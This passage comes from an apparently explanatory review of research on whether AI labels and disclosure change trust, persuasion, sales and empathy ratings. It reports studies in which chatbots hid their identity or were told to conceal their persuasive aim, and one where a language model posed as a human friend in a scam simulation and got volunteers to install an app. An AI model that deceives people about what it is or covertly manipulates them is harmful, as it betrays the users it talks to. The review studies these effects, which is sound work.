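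If people followed the advice because they imagined a sophisticated program, vaguer labels should have had a larger effect. The experiments show no sign of this, though their tasks were too different for a proper test. In the photograph experiment, the label explained that the algorithm's calculations used earlier participants' estimates, and the gap was 0.15. In the song and attraction experiments, the label attributed the estimate only to "an algorithm", and the gaps were 0.16 and 0.12.

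Collins's point still affects how we should use the result, because the experiments measured the effect of the word "algorithm" and whatever it brought to mind in the late 2010s. A reader in 2026 may well picture a large language model, in which case repeating the study with identical wording would test a different belief.

### How both results can hold

The two papers are often cited as opposites, but they asked different questions.

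| | Dietvorst and colleagues | Logg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What participants had seen | In most groups, earlier forecasts and their errors | No earlier performance |
| The alternative to the algorithm | Usually their own forecasts | Usually other people's estimates |
| What they decided | Whose forecasts would set their bonus | Usually how far to move towards the advice |
| Quality of the two sources | The algorithm was more accurate | Usually the same advice under both labels |

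Experience with the algorithm accounts for much of the difference. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people became less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it perform. According to Logg and colleagues, participants in those studies who had seen no forecasts either preferred the algorithm or had no preference. Logg and colleagues complain that other researchers cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which it never claimed.

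Whether people choose an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without any feedback and varied only the alternative to the algorithm. They found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant's judgement, while 66% chose it over their own. Participants were about equally confident in the algorithm in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be ordinary overconfidence.

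People's overconfidence in their own forecasts cannot fully explain why they avoid the model. In the last of their studies, Dietvorst and colleagues had participants choose between the model's forecasts and another person's, and those who had seen the model perform were still less likely to choose it.

Even studies that use the same materials do not always get the same result. Logg and colleagues note that participants in the original airline study who had seen no forecasts showed no preference between themselves and the model. In the repeat, which used similar instructions and a similar online panel, two thirds chose the model.

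Either result may be the relevant one for a deployed product. People who use a navigation app every day will see it make mistakes, so a single study session without feedback captures only their first impression. But someone who uses an algorithm to choose an employee will never find out how the rejected candidates would have done.

### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies. Since the studies use different scales, researchers convert each result to a common unit, usually Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In the figures below, a negative d means people responded less favourably to the AI than to the human. If trust ratings have a standard deviation of one point, a d of −0.2 means people rated the AI a fifth of a point lower than the human on average.

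Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they see it as more capable than humans at the task and see no need for personal treatment. The average d was 0.27 (appreciation) where both conditions held and −0.50 (aversion) otherwise.

MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* reports that people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or identifying a painting's period. They are reluctant to use it for diagnosing skin cancer, even where it does as well as doctors, because they want someone to consider their particular case. It adds that a recruiter may see sorting job applications as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal.

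The theory explains part of the variation. Qin and colleagues also tried classifying tasks by how analytical or emotional they were, which did not predict appreciation. But independent coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment each task needed. Some of the studies date from 2000, and coders working more than 20 years later may see a computer's abilities very differently from the participants.

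Results also varied widely around the average of 0.27. When Qin and colleagues removed eight outlying effects, the average stayed the same, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.37. That interval describes only the uncertainty about the average. The 80% prediction interval, which describes where the result of a new study is likely to fall, ran from −0.14 to 0.67. A new study could therefore quite easily find aversion even when both conditions for appreciation hold.

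Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21, a small aversion to AI. They argue that this resistance depends strongly on context, is changing quickly and is "often an artifact of how researchers study it".

The full results that Zehnle and colleagues posted online give a 95% prediction interval of −1.20 to 0.78 around that average. The individual effects ranged from −2.43 to 1.66, and sampling error accounted for only about 4% of the variation between them. If the true effects follow a bell curve with the estimated spread, about a third of them favour the AI.

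Other reviews and surveys are consistent with these findings. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 effects from more than 119,000 people and found a small and shrinking reluctance to accept AI. *In Praise of Computation* reports that people were about equally divided when asked to choose between a human and an algorithm in various settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

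### Which features of a study change the answer

In a meta-analysis, a moderator is a feature that changes the size of an effect. The moderators below matter most for designing user studies. The averages are from Zehnle and colleagues.

| Feature | Average d |
|---|---|
| Comparison | −0.38 if each participant responded to both human and AI; −0.19 if each responded to one |
| Human alternative | −0.27 for an expert; 0.01 for a non-expert |
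| Outcome | −0.14 for behaviour; −0.23 for other outcomes |
| Label | −0.83 for robots; −0.24 for algorithms; −0.22 for assistants; −0.17 for systems |
| Period | −0.33 before 2010; −0.47 in 2010–14; −0.42 in 2015–19; −0.12 from 2020 |

In a within-subjects design, each participant responds to both a human and an AI, while in a between-subjects design each responds to only one. Aversion was about twice as large within subjects, and Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation between subjects. Seeing both sources probably draws attention to the difference between them, and may also reveal what the researchers are testing. But direct comparison does not always produce aversion, since 75% of people chose the algorithm over another participant when Logg and colleagues let them pick an adviser for the photograph task. Which design better predicts behavior in deployment depends on whether real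 users will also see a human alternative.

People were averse to the machine's advice when the alternative was a human expert, but not when it was an ordinary person. This helps explain the results of Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly other participants. It also means that describing a label only as "human" leaves out whether the adviser was an expert. A study that compares an AI with "another participant" cannot show how patients will compare it with a doctor.

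The evidence is mixed on whether people's attitudes towards AI match their behaviour. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour, so people may praise an AI more readily than they follow it. Zehnle and colleagues found slightly less aversion in studies that measured behaviour, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they classified responses differently, aversion was strongest in feelings (−0.31), weaker in behavioural responses (−0.22) and weakest in judgements such as how competent the AI was (−0.11). A researcher therefore can't assume that the label has the same effect on reliance as on answers to a trust questionnaire.

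The label researchers used, such as "algorithm", "assistant" or "system", made little difference on average. Robots did much worse, but that result comes from only 13 effects, and Qin and colleagues found the opposite, with more appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms. The two teams included different studies, which may explain the disagreement. The text around the label can also matter. *Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 32 experiments on ways of reducing aversion and found an average improvement of 0.23, about as large as the average aversion that Zehnle and colleagues measured. Changing the setting in which people met the algorithm worked best, with an average improvement of 0.55. Promising changes include telling people how many others had found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

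Aversion was much smaller in studies from 2020 onwards. Judgements of competence and performance showed none (0.02), although feelings (−0.17) and behavioural responses (−0.19) remained somewhat negative. The newest studies in the analysis appeared in 2023, so they are weak evidence about people who have since used chatbots every day for years.

Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons in their posted results only weakly support this. The average effect was −0.16 in studies that gave participants a real incentive and −0.22 in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Studies in natural settings showed slightly more aversion than other studies (−0.25 compared with −0.21), but they supplied only 21 of the 440 effects. The within-subjects comparison and the choice of human alternative provide stronger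 evidence that method matters.

### Why there is no standard correction

Suppose researchers hide an AI behind a human label and find that people trust its advice 0.40 standard deviations more than a real person's. This difference is B in the earlier notation, but the researchers want D, the difference when both labels are honest. Subtracting the average aversion of 0.21 gives 0.19, which may not be a reliable estimate of D.

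That figure would be very uncertain. The prediction interval for the label's effect in this particular study runs from −1.20 to 0.78, so D could lie anywhere from −0.80 to 1.18, and the researchers would not know whether people prefer the human or the AI. An average from similar studies would help, but results varied widely even within the categories that Qin and colleagues used.

The average also fails to isolate W + I, the effect of changing the label on the machine's own advice, which researchers need to get from B to D. The meta-analyses include label swaps, but also comparisons in which the two sources really differed. Qin and colleagues, for example, included both the 2015 and the 2019 papers, and participants in the first chose between forecasters of unequal accuracy. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.53 when the AI performed worse than the human, −0.23 when it performed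 equally well and −0.11 when it performed better, so part of their overall average is a response to performance. A blinded study already captures differences in the quality of the advice, so adding such an average to its result could count them twice.

Studies with a neutral label need another figure, the effect of telling participants that "an advisor" is an AI. This effect may be small if most participants had already guessed.

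The effect also changes as people use a product. Findings by Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that someone who at first favours an algorithm may abandon it after seeing it make a few errors. A correction that suits the first session could therefore be wrong for later ones.

In the experiment with faces, the blinded result was only about a quarter of the difference with honest labels. A standard correction that assumed aversion to machine advice would have lowered it further, making the error worse.

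## Does telling people that they are dealing with an AI change what they do?

Blinded studies don't measure W + I, the effect of correcting the label on the machine's output. Researchers can measure it by testing identity disclosure, which means telling people that they are dealing with an AI. This is different from intent disclosure, which means telling them what the AI has been instructed to achieve. In experiments, the effects of identity disclosure have ranged from none detectable to a fall of four fifths in sales. Some of this variation probably comes from what participants already believed about the source, and some from whether they were free to leave.

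### Sales calls from a chatbot

Xueming Luo and three colleagues found the largest effect in a field experiment, *Machines vs. Humans* (2019). More than 6,200 customers received a tightly scripted sales call from either a human worker or a chatbot. The customers were those of a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Of the customers called by the chatbot, some learned what it was at the start, some only after the conversation, and some never.

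Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought from it about as often as from proficient workers, and about four times as often as from inexperienced ones. Telling customers about the chatbot before the conversation reduced the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

That percentage is relative to the undisclosed chatbot's rate. Suppose proficient workers sold to 20 customers in every 100. The undisclosed chatbot would also sell to about 20, the disclosed one to about 4, and inexperienced workers to about 5. If proficient workers are the human comparison, B is close to zero and D is a loss of about four fifths of sales. A blinded study would have found that the chatbot sells as well as a proficient worker, which greatly overestimates its sales when customers are told it is a chatbot.

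Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to customers' beliefs about machines, since the chatbot was competent. Customers who knew they were talking to a chatbot were curt, and their calls were much shorter. They also thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The effect was weaker among people who had used AI before, and the calls took place years before ChatGPT, so there is reason not to expect a fall of this size today. The calls were also unsolicited, so customers had little reason to be patient with the caller.

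Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied calls urging borrowers to repay overdue loans and found AI callers substantially less effective than people. Human callers who took over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers first called by the AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans. Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI was worse at getting promises that felt binding. Borrowers' beliefs about the caller may have contributed to that, but the study compared AI callers with human ones, so it can't show how much of the difference was due to those beliefs.

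### Three experiments on persuasion

Later experiments measured how much AI-written arguments changed people's minds. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote the messages, and the researchers corrected the factual errors. Some participants were told that the author was an "expert AI model", some that it was a human "policy expert", and the rest were not told who the author was.

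Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it rose 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more than with no label, but neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

The comparison with the human label does not rule out a modest effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.89 points, about 30% of the average shift, to a gain of 0.80. When Gallegos and colleagues dropped participants who did not believe their label, the estimated loss grew to 1.82 points, and the interval barely included zero. Older participants were the exception, with a statistically significant loss of 3.13 points under the AI label.

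In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another belief that most experts would reject, over two rounds of live chat. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI, and others were told they were talking to an "expert". Confidence in the belief fell by about 10 points out of 100 for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the AI and "expert" groups.

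Boissin and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two statistical models account for the data. The data favoured a model without the label or the AI's tone by about 518,000 to 1 over a model with six extra terms for the label, the tone and their combinations. If the evidence were spread evenly over the six terms, the odds against each would be about 9 to 1, since 9 to the sixth power is roughly 531,000. This is decent evidence against a label effect, but much weaker than odds of 518,000 to 1.

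In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) used a similar set-up and got a different result. They recruited people in Britain and America with negative attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines. Claude Sonnet 4 argued for three rounds against a COVID-19 conspiracy theory that the participant believed. One group knew they were talking to an AI, while another believed they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a social worker in training. A control group instead chatted with the AI about the fire department.

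Among the 554 people in the analysis, confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points under the AI label and 13 under the human labels, so presenting the AI as human nearly doubled its effect. In the control group, confidence rose by about 1 point. The gap between the labels was 5.88 points (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17). Ballot and colleagues also counted how many people stopped believing the theory, meaning that their confidence fell below the midpoint of the scale. This happened to 12% under the AI label and 18% under the human labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

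| | Gallegos and colleagues | Boissin and colleagues | Ballot and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | One written message | Two rounds of chat | Three rounds of chat |
| Topic | Little-discussed policies | Conspiracy theories and other dubious beliefs | COVID-19 conspiracy theories |
| Human label | Policy expert | "Expert" | Student, journalist or trainee social worker |
| Advantage of the human label | 1.04 points, not significant | Not significant | 5.88 points |

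Earlier research gives little reason to expect a large gap. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis in which Huang and Wang combined 121 experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally good at changing attitudes and actual behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's stated intentions. The analysis appeared in 2023, so it provides little evidence about conversations with recent chatbots.

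The label may matter more when content is convincing only if it came from the right source. A picture of an event is poor evidence once people know that a machine made it, but knowing this doesn't make an argument for importing cheaper drugs any weaker. In two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

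### Why did the label matter for COVID-19 beliefs?

Ballot and colleagues suggest that their result differs from that of Boissin and colleagues because health matters more to people personally, and because people had become warier of AI by the time of the later experiment.

Other health studies offer some support for the idea about personal stakes. Ruben and colleagues found that the chatbot label lowered trust in medical answers. According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this effect. But Ballot and colleagues did not measure how much the conspiracy theories mattered to their participants or compare them with a less personal topic.

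They had also started from the same premise and predicted the opposite result. Because health is a sensitive subject, they expected people to back down more easily in front of a machine, which would not judge them. Well-established theories of persuasion predict instead that people with a lot at stake concentrate on the arguments and pay less attention to the source. High personal stakes could thus explain an advantage for the AI label, an advantage for the human label or no difference, so they are a weak explanation until someone tests them directly.

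Participants rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human and as a greater threat to their freedom and self-image, but these ratings don't show that people are growing warier of AI. Participants gave them after the debate, when the AI had just attacked something they believed, and ratings from one moment can't show a change over time. Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI was shrinking in studies published up to 2023, so the trend would have had to reverse since then. That is possible, but nobody has shown it by repeating the same experiment at different dates.

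The two experiments also differed in how convincingly they presented a human. Boissin and colleagues never said that their "expert" was a person. In their final comments, 45% of the participants given that label clearly wrote as if they had talked to a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. If the label affected only the 45%, a true gap of 5.88 points would shrink to about 2.6 across the whole group and be much easier to miss. However, the result stayed the same when the researchers excluded those who suspected an AI, which counts against this explanation.

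The human labels used by Ballot and colleagues may also have changed what participants thought their partner wanted. Participants read backstories for the supposed humans, including one that described them as journalists being trained to discuss complicated topics. Someone practising a difficult conversation may seem to have no stake in the outcome, and participants rated the supposed humans as more neutral. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable, this difference in neutrality accounted for 3.86 points of extra belief change. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that the backstories may have made the humans look unusually neutral. This explanation seems at least as plausible as the ones they prefer.

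The researchers also removed 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, which is a problem because those who remained may have been more credulous. The AI's style is less likely to be the cause. A second copy of the model rewrote the replies in both groups to sound human, so participants may have disliked an AI that was blunter than usual. But Boissin and colleagues varied the AI's tone as well as the label, and tone made no difference under either label.

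An experiment could test the idea about personal stakes by randomly assigning both the topic and the label. If the idea is right, the label should make more difference for vaccines than for the moon landings among similar people. Adding a human label without a backstory and an AI label with one would separate the effect of the partner's identity from that of its apparent motives. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with identical materials every year or so to test whether people are growing warier.

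Such an experiment would need about 1,500 people to match the precision of Ballot and colleagues, who compared about 370 people across the two labels. Detecting a difference in the label's effect between two topics takes about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size on one topic.

### Disclosing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, separated identity from intent. In late July 2026, days before an EU duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot took effect, they ran an experiment with 1,500 British adults. It worked as follows:

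1. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. They chatted for two to six rounds with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to win them over with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that this was its goal.
3. They rated the policy again and answered questions about the chatbot and the campaign behind it.

One group saw no label. A second group saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat explaining that their partner was an AI chatbot, and a banner repeated this throughout the conversation. The third group saw the same information, but their card also warned that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, described its method and quoted its instructions, including the order to conceal its aim. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to,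 so it could not adapt to the group.

| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| Identity disclosure | 13.1 points |
| Identity and intent disclosure | 6.3 points |

Disclosing the chatbot's intent cut its influence roughly in half. After adjusting for participants' starting attitudes, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimated that influence fell by 6.83 points compared with disclosing only the chatbot's identity (95% confidence interval 4.40 to 9.26). Only 79% of the participants who were told the intent later remembered being told. In an additional analysis, the reduction was estimated at 8.57 points among those who had taken in the disclosure.

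People who knew the chatbot's aim resisted its arguments more. They reported looking harder for flaws, and 15.5% of them openly disagreed in the chat, using phrases such as "not convinced", compared with about 7% in each of the other groups. They found the chatbot colder and more manipulative, though they were not significantly angrier. They also viewed the campaign more negatively and supported stronger penalties against it. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so they didn't escape the chatbot's influence by cutting the conversation short.

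The experiment can't show which part of the disclosure caused the reduction. Learning that a chatbot has orders to hide its aim may put people on guard even if the aim is harmless. The researchers also chose policies on which an earlier chatbot had been especially persuasive, so the average shift would probably be smaller for policies in general. Still, the reduction was about as large for the half of the policies on which people were harder to persuade as for the other half.

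This result also affects how to interpret studies that conceal both the AI and its instructions. Most participants in the study by Jones and colleagues guessed that their adviser was an AI, but they had no similar way to discover that it had been instructed to argue for an assigned answer. If they were like the participants who produced this result, telling them about the instructions would have reduced the model's influence more than telling them it was an AI.

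### Why the identity label had no effect

Identity disclosure made almost no difference in this experiment, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used an equivalence test to support that conclusion. An ordinary significance test may miss an effect just because the study is too small. In an equivalence test, researchers first decide how small an effect must be to count as negligible, then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

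Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set the limit at 3.7 points in either direction, or about 0.15 standard deviations. They ran two one-sided tests, one to rule out a larger reduction and the other to rule out a larger increase. Both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the limits. After adjusting for starting attitudes, the estimated effect of the label was an increase of 0.06 points. The interval ran from −1.97 to 2.08, well inside the limits, so both tests succeeded.

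The choice of limit matters because a reduction of 3.7 points would have been 29% of the chatbot's influence, which few people would call negligible. The data were more precise than the test required, and the interval rules out a reduction of more than about 2 points, or 16%.

This is good evidence that the label had no effect, but weak evidence about hiding an AI's identity, because the researchers changed the stated source while people in all three groups believed practically the same thing about it. At the end, 98% of the people who had seen no label said that they had talked to an AI chatbot, compared with 99% in each of the other groups. Almost 30% of the unlabelled group remembered a label that they had never seen.

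At most 2% of the unlabelled group could have learned anything from the label. Even if it had completely protected those people from persuasion, the average shift would have fallen by only 0.02 × 12.6, or about 0.25 points. An effect that small would also have passed the equivalence test. The experiment measured the effect of reminding people of something they already knew, so it can't show what happens when people discover that a supposed human is a machine.

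The unlabelled group in the experiment on policy messages is more informative for that purpose. In that group, 39% thought that a human had written the message, 31% thought that an AI had, and the rest were unsure. An AI label would have told many of them something new, yet the difference between the AI label and no label was only 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. For short, factual messages about policies that people have not thought much about, identity disclosure seems to have little effect on persuasion.

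### Lower ratings, and the cost of finding out late

Labels have a clearer effect on how people rate emotional support. In the experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, where people received replies about complicated situations in their own lives, honest labels eliminated the AI's advantage in making them feel heard. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe later work by Rubin and colleagues in which every reply came from an AI. People found the replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human. The more they suspected that the supposed human had used AI to edit a reply, the less empathetic they found it.

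It makes sense that an AI label would weaken empathetic replies more than arguments, because people rating how much a reply made them feel heard are partly judging whether someone listened. The label changes that judgment, but it doesn't change the facts in a policy message.

Labels can also affect how people rate factual information. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four real health posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, on subjects such as strep throat and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, no AI had been involved in the posts. Some participants read that AI had generated or edited them, some read that it had not, and the rest read nothing about AI. In the earlier grid, this is a label swap on human content, so it measures W.

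Both AI labels lowered the posts' credibility ratings by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Posts labelled "edited by AI" were rated no more credible than those labelled "generated by AI". Participants who saw an AI label also did worse on a quiz about the posts. Long and colleagues describe this as 17% less information, but based on their statistical model, it is the odds of a correct answer that appear to have fallen by 17%. Participants answered about 79% of the questions correctly overall, so a 17% fall in the odds is a drop of only about three percentage points, or roughly a quarter of a question out of eight.

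Long and colleagues found no effect of the labels on behaviour, which they measured by counting clicks on links to further information. But people clicked on an average of only 0.31 of the four links, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the labels could have halved the odds of a click or doubled them. We therefore can't conclude from this experiment that labels change ratings but not behaviour.

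Another group found out about the AI only after viewing all the posts. Their trust in the CDC was 0.50 points lower than that of people who had seen an AI label from the start, and they thought the agency was less transparent. But unlike the others, this group also read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for posts like these and had decided not to say so. Their lower trust may have come more from the deliberate concealment than from the timing.

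Late disclosure may have looked so much better in Luo and colleagues' sales experiment, where it reduced the damage, because the experiment measured purchases. A customer who has already had the conversation may still buy, even if they think less of the company. Purchases therefore reflect the benefit of hiding the chatbot but may miss the damage to the company's reputation, which matters more to an organisation that needs people to trust it next year.

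### When people can choose

Most of these experiments assigned a source to each participant, but outside the laboratory people often choose one. In the first of four studies by Wenger and colleagues, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as the sudden death of a parent. Each time, they picked a card from either a deck marked "human" or a deck marked "AI", then received and rated a reply that really came from that source.

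In one study, participants chose a human over the AI 57% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher on a seven-point scale. In the other studies, people chose a human 58% to 62% of the time and still rated the AI higher. The AI's ratings were only about 0.2 points higher when the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other people whose replies earlier raters had found especially empathetic.

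In the last study, 148 people described events in their own lives, knowing they would later receive real replies to two of them. They asked for a human to reply 58% of the time, but again rated the AI's replies slightly higher. About a quarter of participants in the first and last studies, however, chose the AI most of the time.

If the researchers had assigned the replies, they would have seen that people preferred what the AI wrote, but not that many people would rather not ask it. Disclosure can likewise reduce an AI's influence on the public by discouraging people from talking to it, even when an experiment correctly finds that disclosure does not change the AI's influence on those who do.

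Suppose a campaign's chatbot contacts 100 people without identifying itself. Sixty reply, and the conversation shifts their views by 12 points on average, which is 7.2 points per person contacted. If the campaign discloses the AI and only 40 people reply, the same 12-point shift comes to 4.8 points per person contacted. Disclosure has reduced the chatbot's influence by a third, but a researcher who studied only completed conversations would report that it had no effect.

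Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they could not measure this. Of the 1,025 people who reached one of their disclosure cards, only 15 left before the chat began. But these people had signed up for a paid study and had to complete two rounds of conversation before they could continue. The customers in the sales experiment had no such obligation, and their calls became much shorter once they knew they were talking to a machine.

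## Can a study still hide an AI, and what if participants guess?

Calling an AI "an advisor" does not hide it if its messages reveal what it is. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, 98% of the people who saw no label still recognised the chatbot. When participants guess that they are dealing with an AI, a blinded study mixes reactions to a hidden AI with reactions to a known one. In the last of their four experiments, Jones and colleagues gave an AI and a human the same neutral name and then asked participants which they had talked to.

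### Learning whether to follow an adviser

Participants in all four experiments answered two-option questions, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if both were the same size, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers gave the adviser an answer to defend in each conversation. Depending on the group, that answer was right in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

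People learned to discount a bad adviser only if they saw the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, in Experiment 1, 95% of participants ended up agreeing with an adviser that had always been right, and 61% with one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, in Experiment 2, 90% agreed with the reliable adviser and 89% with the unreliable one. Experiment 3 randomly assigned people to feedback or no feedback and tested them on questions they had answered correctly and confidently. With feedback, agreement was 67% for the reliable adviser and 21% for the unreliable one. Without it, agreement was 38% for the reliable adviser and 48% for the unreliable one, a difference that could be due to chance.

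Experiment 3 also included bare hints, single messages that gave an answer and no argument. Hints persuaded 17% of people and conversations 42%. But the researchers described the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner only as "an advisor", so the different labels could account for some of the 25-point gap. The exit surveys in these three experiments did not ask students whether they thought the advisor was human.

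### A person and GPT-5 under one name

Experiment 4 did include that question. It worked as follows:

1. The researchers recruited American adults through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. They needed many people online at once so that they could pair them up.
2. Each participant had a 70% chance of going into the human condition, where one member of each pair became the adviser and the other took advice. The rest took advice from OpenAI's GPT-5, because GPT-4.5 was no longer available.
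3. Anyone who waited three minutes without finding a partner got GPT-5 instead.
4. Human advisers had the same task as GPT-5, to argue for an assigned answer. In 48% of rounds, this was the opposite of the answer they had given themselves.
5. People taking advice read only that they would talk to "an advisor". They saw the correct answer after each of the five conversations.
6. At the end, they chose between "human" and "AI model", rated their confidence in that choice and explained it.

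Participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of rounds and with human advisers in 65%. These figures include rounds in which participant and adviser agreed from the start, so they understate how much more persuasive GPT-5 was. In the first round, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who initially disagreed with it, and human advisers persuaded 50%. In the last round, where the adviser always disagreed, the figures work out to about 71% and 48%.

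A good record also helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisers. GPT-5 won the last round 90% of the time after four correct answers and 55% after two. Human advisers won it 51% and 45% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance.

The neutral label didn't hide GPT-5, since 94% of the people who talked to it identified it as an AI. But 53% of those with a human adviser also answered "AI", so some of the 94% may have been guessing. If people who can't tell say "AI" 53% of the time, then about 87% recognised GPT-5 and another 7% guessed correctly.

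The messages offered an obvious clue. GPT-5's had a median length of 237 characters, against 56 for the humans', but the gaps between messages were about the same, at around half a minute, so GPT-5 produced text nearly five times as fast.

### What explains the 18-point gap?

The gap between 83% and 65% is good evidence of what happens when GPT-5 replaces a particular kind of human adviser and neither is labeled. The gap includes the effects of everything that changed with the adviser.

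The human advisers were fellow participants with no special knowledge of the subject. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". In 9% of conversations, the human didn't argue for the assigned answer at all. That explains only a little of the gap in persuasion, since the humans who argued for their answer won over just 54% of the people who disagreed with them. A physics teacher might have done much better, so the result does not show that GPT-5 is more persuasive than an expert.

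It also doesn't show that people put more trust in an AI because it is an AI. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 knew what it was, so their average is close to Y(M,m), the result for an openly labelled machine. The people with human advisers were split, with 47% believing they had a human and 53% believing they had an AI. If beliefs work like labels, their average is a blend of Y(H,h) and Y(H,m), and the measured gap is roughly

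D − 0.53 × W

where D is the deployment contrast and W is the effect of taking a human for an AI. If that mistake makes people 10 points more likely to agree, D is about 23 points. If it makes them 10 points less likely, D is about 13.

The experiment gives weak evidence about W. In the last round, people who thought their human adviser was an AI and people who thought they had a human adviser were persuaded at nearly the same rate, 51% and 47%. But with only about 120 people in the comparison, the true difference could be almost 20 points in either direction. Participants also stated their belief after the conversations, so a convincing argument may have made an adviser seem more like an AI. The GPT-5 group provides even weaker evidence, because only nine people in it thought they had talked to a human.

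Another weakness is that 66 of the 141 people who took advice from GPT-5 (47%) were in that group because they had failed to find a partner, rather than by random assignment. GPT-5 kept its advantage when Jones and colleagues left these people out. The problem was probably small anyway, since whether another participant was free has little to do with how easily someone changes their mind.

Researchers would have to show the same messages under both an AI label and a human label to find out whether people judge an AI more favorably because it is an AI.

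### A week of messages

Concealment seems to have lasted much longer in a study of online scams in which criminals befriend people by text before asking for money. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) asked volunteers, mostly from a university community, to text each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers believed both were people, but one was a language model. After seven days, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Thirty-two people enrolled, and the analysis included the 22 who finished.

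Participants reported more trust in the AI than in the human, and 46% installed the app the AI recommended, compared with 18% for the human's. Scammers would not disclose that they were using an AI, so the blinded comparison is the relevant one. But the AI recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, and they gave different reasons for installing them. Some people may have had more use for the productivity app.

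The percentages also represent only ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the human's. Because the same 22 people dealt with both partners, the test depends on how many installed one app but not the other. The difference is significant at the 5% level in an exact test only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The trust ratings are stronger evidence than the installations.

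At the end, the researchers told participants that one of their partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 chose correctly. Some had briefly had doubts during the week, but nearly all of these participants had concluded that the partner was human. Gressel and colleagues think this was most likely hindsight bias, meaning that people reinterpreted oddities they had earlier explained away.

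People could have done this well without any bias. Suppose a participant thought there was a 5% chance that partner A was an AI and a 0.5% chance that partner B was. Neither doubt is strong enough to change how she chats. Once she learns that exactly one of them was an AI, the same doubts imply about a 91% chance that it was partner A. So a high score on this question is compatible with successful concealment during the week. It measures whether people can tell which of two partners is more like a machine, which is much easier than noticing unprompted that one of them is an AI.

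### Short chats and group chats

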